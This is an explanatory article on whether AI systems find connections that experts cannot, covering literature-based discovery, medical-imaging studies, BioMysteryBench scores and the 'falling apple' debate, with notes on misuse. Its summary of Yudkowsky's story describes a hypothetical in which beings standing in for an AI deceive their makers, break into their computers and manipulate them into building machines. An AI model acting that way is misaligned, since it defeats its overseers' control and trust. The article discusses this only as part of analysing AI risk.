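# Whether AI can find connections in data that people cannot, and what that means for misuse

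## What it means to find a connection that people cannot

AI systems, especially large language models (programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text), can search more material than any person could read. Researchers use them to find relations between facts or measurements, such as which genes are associated with which diseases, which transactions belong to the same fraud, or which anonymous posts come from the same writer. People in AI safety debate how far this ability goes beyond that of human experts and whether someone could use the results to hurt people. Part of the disagreement arises because "beyond" can refer to several different human limitations.

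Here, a connection is a relation between facts or measurements that holds in the world and that someone could infer from available data. This definition excludes coincidences that appear in one year's figures and vanish the next, as well as true relations for which no existing record provides evidence.

### Cost, detection and understanding

A tenant might suspect that one landlord is letting hundreds of flats under different names, because the same phone number and the same photograph of a kitchen keep appearing in the advertisements. Anyone who read all twenty thousand advertisements would see the connection, but that would take more time or money than anyone would spend. A machine that finds it does what a person could have done, but with much less time or money.

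A mechanic with thirty years of experience might play a recording of a car engine repeatedly and hear nothing wrong, while a program that measures the same recording picks out a faint irregularity that tends to precede a failed bearing. This is a gap in detection, because the signal is in the data but experts who look for it do not find it. More time listening would not help the mechanic, though more time reading advertisements would certainly help the tenant.

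A supermarket manager's ordering software forecasts bread sales from a weighted mix of four hundred quantities. She can compare the forecast with the till every evening, and it keeps turning out right, but she cannot say why the formula works even with all of it in front of her. This is a gap in understanding, where people cannot follow why a connection holds even when someone shows it to them. Gaps in understanding and gaps in detection can occur separately. The mechanic, for example, may know immediately which part is wearing out when he sees the irregularity on a screen.

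Each of these gaps can change. A mechanic with a sound analyser may hear what a mechanic with headphones missed, so any claim about what "people" cannot find is a claim about particular experts with particular tools. If those experts never looked, they are as likely to have reported nothing because a search would take too much time or money as because they could not detect the connection.

People can also fail to find a connection because the data contains none. A complete record of past draws in a fair lottery contains no information about next Saturday's numbers, so neither a statistician nor a supercomputer can use it to predict them better than chance. This can look the same as a connection that people cannot detect, since experts search and find nothing in both cases. The way to tell them apart is to find a predictor that succeeds on new data. Until someone does, it remains possible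 either that a machine could find a connection or that there is none.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The standard example of an unnoticed connection in published research dates from 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil in the diet might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Swanson was a mathematician by background, not a physician (Bekhuis, 2006, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*). He had run no experiment. Both halves of his argument were already in the medical journals, and he coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for such material.

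His reasoning follows what the field now calls the A-B-C pattern. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, put it as a simple syllogism: if one literature connects A with B, and a separate literature connects B with C, then A may have something to do with C. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, Swanson went through it in this order:

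1. He started from A, Raynaud's syndrome, and searched the literature for it. A few reports described patients whose blood was unusually viscous and whose red cells deformed less easily than normal.
2. He took these properties of the blood as B, and searched for articles about them whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Those articles led him to C. Dietary fish oil lowers the viscosity of blood and makes red cells more deformable.

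Thilakaratne and colleagues mention that platelet clumping also links the two subjects, since it is high in Raynaud's patients and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces it. They also stress that neither set of articles mentioned or cited the other, and that no one had cited the two sets together.

A search of this kind can be "open" or "closed". In an open search, the searcher knows only the problem, A, and has to find both C and the Bs that link it to A. In a closed search, the searcher already suspects that A and C are related and looks for the Bs that would explain the link. An open search is much harder because every B leads to many Cs. Accounts differ on which type Swanson used. The order of steps in *EpiphaNet* fits an open search, but Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, writes that Swanson did not use an open search here,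 and that a method like his has to begin with a guess that A and C are related.

The pattern produces only a hypothesis. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, in which case thinning it would not help. The discovery also required no more than human ability. Swanson worked mostly by hand, from the titles of articles, and only later built software (Arrowsmith, with Neil Smalheiser) to automate part of the job. Anyone who had both sets of articles could follow the argument, so the obstacle was the effort needed to find it.

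*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers timed how long the patients' fingers withstood cold before the blood flow stopped. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another underlying disease, five of the eleven on fish oil no longer had an attack in the cold test at six or twelve weeks, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, a short letter to a journal, Swanson (1989) cited an early report of this trial as support for his method.

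Little research followed it. Wren searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and the last reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was one symptom of a wider syndrome. A pooled analysis, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), covered three trials of essential fatty acids, the family that includes the active ingredients of fish oil, and found that the nutritional supplements under study made no significant difference. It rated most trials of alternative treatments as poor and the evidence on nearly all of the treatments as inconclusive. *Nutritional Strategies to Increase Nitric Oxide Signaling in Raynaud's Phenomenon* says of complementary therapies for the condition that "none has proven its efficacy".

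The text-mining literature makes much stronger claims than the medical literature, with both Wren and Thilakaratne and colleagues writing of proof. The fairest reading is that Swanson found a new and reasonable hypothesis, that one small trial supported it for some patients, and that nobody has settled the matter since.

### Counting the pairs

PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index of biomedical research, holds more than 40 million citations and abstracts, according to *Standalone Intra-Articular Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders*, a review that searched PubMed in March 2026. Forty million papers form about 800 trillion different pairs (n papers form n(n − 1)/2). A reader who compared one pair a second without stopping would need about 25 million years.

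Specialisation helps less than one might hope. Someone who knows 5,000 papers well could compare about 12.5 million pairs, which is one 64-millionth of the total. Even a million such specialists with no pairs in common would cover less than 2 percent. Most of the remaining pairs straddle two fields, as fish oil and Raynaud's did.

A computer making a billion comparisons a second could check the 800 trillion pairs in a little over nine days. A language model does not need to go through them one at a time. It is trained on both literatures and stores what it retains in a single set of parameters, so a question about Raynaud's can in principle call up a fact about fish oil, whichever journal the fact came from. How reliably current models make such links is a separate, empirical question.

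Nearly all the pairs that can be linked through an intermediate term are worthless. Wren processed 12.9 million abstracts and titles and recorded which of 112,805 diseases, drugs, genes and other items occurred together. About 10.9 million pairs did, which is under 0.2 percent of those possible. Yet a single intermediate was enough to link a typical item to most of the others, because a few terms are very common. "Blood" occurred in 17.5 percent of the records, and an A-B-C chain through it can link almost any two items. According to Wren, inferable links are abundant, and the hard part is telling which of them are informative.

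Wren's remedy was to compare how often two terms occur together with how often they would by chance. If each term appears in 10 percent of records, both would appear together in 1 percent by chance. His score divides the actual share by that expected share, so a score of 1 means that the presence of one term does not help predict the other. For an indirect link, he scored each chain by the weaker of its two steps, then averaged the scores of all the chains. This moved vague terms down the list, but it also moved Swanson's discovery, fish oil, from 1,025th among the candidates for Raynaud's when Wren merely counted shared intermediates to 1,512th. His records ran to 2003 and his list mixed known links with new ones, so these ranks are only a rough guide to what a searcher in 1986 would have faced.

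*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* comes closer to that situation because it used only records from before 1986. Fish oil ranked 141st when every linking concept counted, and 45th in the best variant, where a trained classifier and a subject filter removed most of the links. Even with the better list, a researcher starting from the top would have seen 44 other ideas first.

### Hits, misses and harm

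Five standard terms describe this problem and how it relates to misuse. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct. In the unfiltered search for the fish-oil link, 148 of 1,852 linking concepts counted as useful, a precision of 8 percent. Recall is the share of the true cases that a system finds. A system can easily have one without the other. For example, a program that labels every pair of concepts in PubMed a discovery has perfect recall, but its precision is too low for it to be useful.

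A system's precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is in the population searched. If one PubMed pair in a billion hides a useful connection (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), there are 800,000 to find. A system that has a recall of 90 percent and wrongly flags one in a million worthless pairs would find 720,000 of them, along with about 800 million false alarms. Its precision would be roughly 0.09 percent, or one good answer in 1,100. The 1989 trial took 32 patients and 17 weeks to check one idea, and nobody would run 1,100 such trials for a single success. The same precision might be tolerable where a check takes seconds, as it can with software.

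Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using only the tools they already had. If a novice would succeed 2 times in 100 with textbooks and a search engine, and 5 times in 100 with those plus an AI system, the uplift is 3 percentage points. Advice that was already easy to find and follow gives no uplift, even if it is alarming.

The remaining term, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2011 paper, he used it for risks that arise from finding or spreading true information, rather than from lies or errors. Literature search has long carried such risks. Bekhuis lists viruses as weapons, along with migraine and magnesium, among the subjects to which Swanson later applied his method.

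### Three views

One view is that machines already find things in data that specialists miss when they examine the same data. Supporters of a second view expect far more capable future AI to draw far more from records that people already hold, which would make today's results a poor guide to the danger. A third view is that AI's advantage over people stays small, because much of what an attacker would want to know is in no record at all, and the rest still takes tests, materials and skill to act on. The first two views are compatible, and someone who holds the third can accept that machines beat experts at particular tasks.

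People disagree most sharply about three things. The first is whether the discoveries AI systems have made so far are new, or whether the answers were already in the material the systems learned from. The second is how often a finding leads to harm, and what else has to go right for the attacker before it does. The third is safeguards, most of which work from a list of known dangers that cannot include a connection nobody has recognised.

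## The view that machines already see what experts cannot

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known general argument that machines will notice connections people have missed. Other supporters cite specific tests in which a program detected something in an image or dataset that specialists had not.

### Hinton's argument from compression

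A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), Hinton said the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. MIT Sloan reports him as saying a thousand times. There is no agreed way to measure how much a person knows, so both figures are rough, but GPT-4 was clearly trained on text from far more fields than anyone could study. Hinton adds that copies of a model can share what they learn, so one system can hold knowledge that would otherwise be spread over thousands of specialists.

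Hinton then extends this argument to analogies. A network with a great deal to store and relatively few connections cannot store every fact separately. It stores what several facts have in common only once, and in doing so records a likeness between them. Since its training data spans fields that no single person combines, some of those likenesses should be ones that no person has noticed. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he also says that analogical reasoning, which older rule-based programs did badly, is "particularly easy" for large networks.

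Hinton often illustrates this by describing how he asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025 that the model answered that the two differ enormously in energy and speed but are both chain reactions. A compost heap produces heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as the number of neutrons grows.

The answer is good, but it is weak evidence that AI can make new discoveries. Hinton named both the heap and the bomb, so this was a closed search, and the model did not have to do the harder work of finding the pair. People had also come close to this analogy already. Gardening guides commonly use "critical mass", a term from nuclear physics, for the size a heap must reach before it will heat up.

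A language model learns to predict text, and two subjects can share vocabulary and phrasing without sharing any mechanism. Some of the similarities a network stores will therefore reflect only how people write. Hinton's argument from compression gives good reason to expect unnoticed connections inside these models, but not to expect that anyone can tell them from the rest. The argument also mainly concerns the time and effort needed to find connections, because a person who had time to read everything might draw the same analogies. Evidence that machines can detect what experts cannot has to come from cases where experts had the same data in front of them.

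### Sex, race and fingerprints

Three studies of images, published between 2018 and 2024, became standard examples of such cases. All three used single-task networks, which are much narrower than current language models.

In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients. Besides estimating age and blood pressure, the network could tell a patient's sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that it would give a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ophthalmologists had looked at such photographs for generations without learning to tell men's eyes from women's,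 though they had little reason to try because medical records already list a patient's sex.

Later work confirmed that the signal is real and explained some of it. Edward Korot and colleagues trained a new model on 84,743 photographs (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021). It was right on 78.6 percent of 252 images from a different source. It did noticeably worse on eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision, which suggests that part of the signal lies there. Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues had already measured features visible to people in photographs of 112 young adults, such as the shape of the optic disc and the course of the blood vessels. A simple statistical formula based on those features reached an AUC of about 0.78 (*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans to Determine Sex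 of Individuals*, 2020). People who know what to measure can therefore recover much, but not all, of what the network found.

The X-ray result is harder to explain. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks also did well on CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and spine. Radiologists do not think they can tell a patient's race from such images. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of diseases each gave 0.61. The networks kept much of their accuracy even after the researchers had filtered the images until no anatomy was recognisable.

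William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (2024) later showed that technical factors, including the angle of the X-ray and the processing of the image, shifted the networks' predictions of race. These factors explain only part of the effect, but they mean that the networks were using information about how hospitals take and process X-rays as well as information about patients' bodies.

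The fingerprint study has held up least well as a discovery. Forensic examiners match a print to the finger that left it and generally treat prints from one person's different fingers as unrelated. In *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, Gabe Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 60,000 prints to judge whether two prints from different fingers came from the same person. It was right about 77 percent of the time when given a single pair. The network relied mostly on the direction of the ridges near the centre of the print, whereas examiners concentrate on the points where ridges end or fork.

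Forensic scientists objected that they had long known about this resemblance. Francis Galton, a pioneer of fingerprinting, tabulated the tendency of one person's fingers to share a pattern in his 1892 book *Finger Prints*. Guo and colleagues measured the resemblance far more precisely than Galton could, but the experts had been working on a different problem and had not tried and failed to find it. An accuracy of 77 percent would also be of limited use in a large search. If the network wrongly matched 23 percent of strangers, comparing one print with those of 10,000 people would produce about 2,300 false matches.

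### Unintended cues

Lotter's finding illustrates a general objection to results like these, that a network may succeed by using a cue nobody meant it to use. The classic demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), in which John Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 percent of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other. A network could tell which system an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time, so it could predict pneumonia fairly well from the source alone. The model trained on the pooled images had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.82 on images from a third system.

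The objection is strong against claims of discoveries about biology. A network that has learned which hospital treats the sickest patients has found a real pattern in its data, but a doctor elsewhere cannot use it. Testing on data from a new source reveals many such patterns, which is one reason the retinal result is more convincing than most.

This objection is weaker for misuse. Someone who wants to infer patients' race from one hospital's X-rays does not care whether the clue is in the ribs or in the machine's settings, as long as it works on the images they have. Similarly, language models can sometimes name the author of a single unsigned passage, and someone misusing them does not need to know which feature of the writing identifies the author.

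### BioMysteryBench

None of the three image studies gave a full panel of specialists the same task under the same conditions. BioMysteryBench, a test of bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer), comes closer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) explains why the company did not simply grade models against the conclusions of published research. Its example is metformin, a common diabetes drug that works for some patients and not for others. A 2011 paper reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond. A year later, a test of the same variant in people with pre-diabetes found no effect, and an analysis that pooled five groups of patients then found a real but smaller effect. A model graded against any one of these papers would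 lose marks for disagreeing with choices on which competent scientists differ.

BioMysteryBench therefore uses questions whose answers someone controlled or measured separately. Specialists wrote 99 questions about real datasets, most of them records of DNA or RNA. One type of task is to identify the gene that experimenters disabled, given measurements of how active every gene was in the altered cells and in normal ones. Another is to identify the virus that infected a patient, which a separate laboratory test has already established. Others are to identify the organ a set of cells came from, or the two people in a group who are the parents of a third.

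Question writers also had to submit a "validation notebook", a worked analysis showing that the signal is in the data. This solves much of the problem of telling a connection that people cannot detect from one that does not exist. Writing the notebook is easier than answering the question, because the writer starts from the answer. Someone who knows which gene the experimenters disabled only has to show that its activity has dropped, while a solver has to pick it out from some 20,000 human genes, many of which will have changed in activity as a side effect. Anthropic therefore says that the notebooks do not guarantee that anyone could find the answer from scratch.

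Up to five experts then tried each question. Anthropic called the 76 questions that at least one expert answered correctly "human-solvable". It checked the rest with additional experts, discarded four as faulty, and called the remaining 23 "human-difficult". The models worked in a software environment with standard tools and could install others and download reference data from public databases. Each model tried every question five times, and only its final answer counted.

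Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the first round, averaged 29.6 percent on the 23 hard questions and 82.6 percent on the solvable ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 5.2 percent on the hard questions and 36.8 percent on the solvable ones.

Anthropic also read the records of how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached its answers. The model often combined its analysis of the data with what it had learned from a vast number of papers, where a person would have had to join several databases or pool many studies. When its first method left the answer uncertain, it tried several others and chose the answer they agreed on. It sometimes recognised a sequence or a pattern of gene activity directly, where the experts had run a program to identify it. But on one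 of the solvable questions, its prior knowledge led it to the wrong answer.

These methods suggest more than one kind of gap. A person with enough time could join the databases, so a question that Opus 4.6 solved that way is evidence of a gap in speed. Anthropic did not report how long its experts spent on each question, so it is hard to say how many of the 23 belong in this group. Direct recognition is more likely to reflect a gap in detection, although biologists do this too. Anthropic notes that a scientist discovered an important control sequence in DNA by noticing that the letters TATA kept turning up in front of genes.

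### How far the panel's failure can be trusted

The way Anthropic chose the hard questions favours the machine. A question went into the hard set only if every expert had failed it, so the panel's score on that set had to be zero, and almost any new solver would do better. If each expert had a 10 percent chance of answering a question, all five would fail it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and a panel of three would fail it 73 percent of the time. A sixth expert of the same ability would still solve one such question in ten. A fair comparison would set the 30 percent against that sixth expert's score, which Anthropic did not measure. The Decoder also notes that a larger panel, or one with different specialists, might have solved some of the 23.

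There are also only 23 questions, so a score of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. The same model might score anywhere from 11 to 49 percent on a new set of similar questions, though averaging five tries per question narrows this range somewhat.

The models were also much less consistent on the hard questions. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyse how often each model repeated its successes. Of the solvable questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86 percent right in at least four of the five tries. On the hard set, that share fell to 44 percent, and it got another 44 percent right only once or twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share it got right in at least four tries fell from 75 to 22 percent.

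These percentages, together with Opus 4.6's average of 23.5 percent on the hard set, imply that it solved nine of the 23 questions at least once, and only four of them reliably. The occasional successes could be guesses, since a question about which organ some cells came from has a limited number of plausible answers. The four reliable successes are harder to explain as guesses. A solver with a one-in-four chance of guessing right on each independent try would get at least four of five tries right on about one question in 64. But a model's tries are not fully independent, and one that answers "liver" whenever it is unsure will be right all five times if the cells came from a liver.

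Later models have scored higher, but on a different set of questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported that the company had removed three solvable questions and six hard ones after outside feedback, leaving 73 solvable and 17 hard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, gives scores for models from three companies, and those scores are consistent with five tries at each of 17 hard questions.

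| Model | Hard questions | Score on hard set | Score on solvable set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 5.2% | 36.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 23.5% | 77.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 23 | 29.6% | 82.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 | 34.1% | 87.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 (inferred) | 41.2% | 80.6% | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 42.4% | 88.5% | Anthropic |
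| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 (inferred) | 43.5% | 87.1% | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 17 | 46.5% | 89.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 (inferred) | 49.4% | 83.8% | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 49.4% | 90.1% | Anthropic |

Some of the rise comes from removing six questions. If Mythos Preview had never solved any of those six, its score would rise from 29.6 percent on the old set to 40 percent on the new one with no change in ability. Opus 5 would still be ahead by about nine points, which is well within the margin of error for 17 questions. The gap between Haiku 4.5 and the models of mid-2026 is far too large to come from the removals.

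Including the four questions it discarded before release, Anthropic has now withdrawn ten of the 27 that its panel could not solve, compared with three of the 76 that the panel could. Experts fail faulty questions as well as difficult ones, so the faulty ones will end up in any set made up of questions that experts failed. Some of the remaining 17 hard questions may still have unnoticed problems.

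Outside checks support the overall scores but do not confirm the score on the hard questions. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a ranking by a company that tests AI models, lists an average of 79.3 percent for Opus 5 over three runs of the whole benchmark. Anthropic's figures for the two sets combine to about 82 percent. The difference is small, especially since Vals AI used its own software and counted refusals to answer as failures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 81.1 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI did not publish separate results for the hard questions.

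The Decoder describes another benchmark, CompBioBench from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, as independent confirmation. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 scored 81 percent on the benchmark's 100 tasks and 69 percent on the hardest. These scores are good evidence that the models can do bioinformatics. But Anthropic gives no human scores for comparison, so the results cannot confirm that a model succeeds where experts fail.

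Unintended cues may be a problem here too. A data file might contain some trace of the laboratory that produced it, and a model that had read that laboratory's papers could guess the experiment from the trace. Vals AI instructed the grading program to flag cheating and reports finding none. This makes crude shortcuts less likely, but a model that recognised a famous dataset and then ran a sensible analysis anyway would be hard to catch.

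Vals AI's results also show why someone needs to check the models' answers. When models were wrong, they were mostly confident, although OpenAI's models were more likely than others to express doubt. BioMysteryBench has an answer key, so these errors can be caught. Someone using Opus 5 on a question with no known answer would pay about three dollars, wait a little over half an hour and receive a confident reply. If the question were as hard as those in the hard set, the reply would be wrong about half the time.

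Even allowing for these objections, current models reliably find answers that several specialists missed, though only on a handful of questions about real data. The number of such questions seems to be growing. Nobody has shown that the specialists could not have found those answers with more time or a larger panel. Somebody also knew every answer before the test began, so the benchmark results differ from claims of outright discovery. One such claim concerns an enzyme system that Anthropic says Claude helped to find, and its novelty is disputed.

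### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The evidence so far concerns what people can find. The best-known experiment on what they can understand comes from chess, where machines have been stronger than any human for decades and clearly see things that people miss. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and teach them to some of the world's best players.

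AlphaZero does not state its ideas in words, so the researchers had to find them in the numbers that its network computes for each position. Their method had four steps:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play to another, and compared the network's internal activity for the two lines. A consistent difference between the better and the worse lines gave them a candidate "concept", which is a direction in that activity.
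2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the stronger program's moves more often on new positions.
3. They tested whether it was new, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured the concept better than patterns from human games did.
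4. They turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four top grandmasters.

The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first, though the amount of improvement varied widely. The researchers did not explain any concept in words, so whatever the grandmasters learned came from studying examples.

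This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people can follow what machines find, but the study was very small. It had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from ordinary practice or from which puzzles happened to come last. The score counted agreement with AlphaZero's choice of move, and a strong player might learn to predict those choices without understanding why the moves work. In the second step, the researchers also discarded every concept that a weaker network could not learn, which removed the ideas most likely to be beyond human understanding. The experiment therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas can be taught, but not how many cannot.

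## The view that far more capable systems would draw far more from the same data

BioMysteryBench and the chess study tested existing programs. Some people in AI safety think such results are a poor guide to the long run, because a far more capable system could learn things from existing records that no current program or expert can. The best-known argument for this view is a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI.

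### The story and the apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. People read the changes as a string of binary digits. When the changes stop after about a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photograph.

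The bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and neighbouring cells resemble each other more in one direction than in the other. Physicists use clues like this to develop a theory that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space. They guard against fitting a theory to noise by showing gifted students only the first 32 rows and checking how well the students' theories predict the other 224. A second grid, which arrives ten years later, fits the five-dimensional theory and looks nothing like what the main rival theory predicted.

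The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. Humans learn enough about them to talk their way onto the senders' internet, break into their computers and trick one sender into building machines for humanity, without the senders suspecting anything. The humans in the story stand in for an AI, and the senders for its makers.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence in what he observed, so a much better reasoner would need to observe far less. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" (one that updates its probabilities correctly on each new piece of evidence) watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame. He allows that Newton's mechanics might rank higher, but general relativity would be "still a hypothesis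 under direct consideration". The system might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit cannot rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no answers can therefore pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), but not from a billion. Repetition adds nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. He argues that this limit is far above anything people achieve, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to it either.

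### Solomonoff induction

The standard Yudkowsky has in mind is Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of data, and it works as follows:

1. Take every possible program and give it a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. Shorter programs count as simpler, so a program of 100 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one of 110 bits.
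2. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data seen so far.
3. Predict the next piece of data by letting the surviving programs vote in proportion to their weights.

If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the data x, then the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) divided by the sum of M(x0) and M(x1). Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A program that prints "01" forever matches them, and so does one that prints these ten digits and then only ones. The first program is shorter, so the method gives a high probability to a 0 coming next. If the next digit is a 1, the first program is ruled out.

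The data affect the outcome only by ruling out programs, so two programs that print exactly the same thing keep the same relative weight however much data anyone observes.

No computer can carry out this method in full. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will print x, and some programs run for a very long time before they print anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Similar reasoning rules out a general procedure for determining whether a program will ever print another digit. Someone could keep adding the weights of programs as they print x, but could never know how much weight was still missing.

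A time limit on each program would solve that problem, but there would still be far too many programs to run. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system could search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and Solomonoff's theory gives no guidance on which fraction. The theory therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that the ceiling is high, but not any particular claim about how close a machine could get to it.

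### What the webcam would record

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The reply grants a good deal. A single image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. From two images in which the apple has turned slightly, a system might infer that it is looking at a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame shows that speed can change. But the returns then diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

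At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second. Gravity makes the distances the apple moves in the first and second intervals differ by about 1.1 centimetres, or 11 pixels if each pixel covers a millimetre, which a webcam can measure. But three positions give only one such difference, so the system could not check whether the acceleration was constant.

The footage also contains no sign that masses attract one another. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. As titotal notes, this looks like evidence against Newton's law to anyone who does not know about the Earth. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each a little over a nanometre in ten seconds (titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller, after a slip in dividing by the mass). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple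 several billion times harder. Explaining the fall by attraction would require an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

At the Earth's surface, relativity changes the strength of gravity by a fraction of roughly gR/c², where g is the acceleration of a falling object, R is the Earth's radius and c is the speed of light. This is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so over a one-metre fall the apple's position changes by about 0.7 nanometres, less than a millionth of the distance that one pixel covers.

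Even a perfect camera would not help much. A system with no earlier data about the Earth would have no expected value for the strength of gravity, so it would include the extra 0.7 nanometres in its measurement of that strength. The effects it could not include this way depend on the apple's speed and are on the order of 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

The system therefore cannot use the video to choose between Newton and Einstein, because both theories predict the same pixels. Only a preference for simplicity could bring general relativity into consideration at all, and the weight the system gave it would depend on how many more bits it needs than Newton's theory. Ten extra bits would give it about a thousandth of the weight of Newton's theory, and a hundred would give it less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. Neither Yudkowsky nor titotal gives the number of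 extra bits, which depends partly on the programming language.

### Is relativity the simpler theory?

Readers of the forum LessWrong, where titotal also posted the critique, raised several objections. The best is that Newton's theory may not be simpler than Einstein's. Einstein's equations are very short when written in the mathematics of curved spaces, and a superintelligence might find that mathematics as natural as people find ordinary geometry. People also tend to confuse how hard a theory is to state with how hard it is to calculate with. Someone who believed in general relativity would still use Newton's formulas for a falling apple, because they are quicker and accurate enough.

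titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and does not need curved space. For a falling apple, a program could leave out both theories and just add a constant downward acceleration. But titotal also conceded that general relativity could count as the simplest explanation for somebody who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. This seems right, and it moves the argument away from three frames of video and towards systems that have read a great deal of physics, such as the models researchers have trained on old texts to see whether they rediscover relativity.

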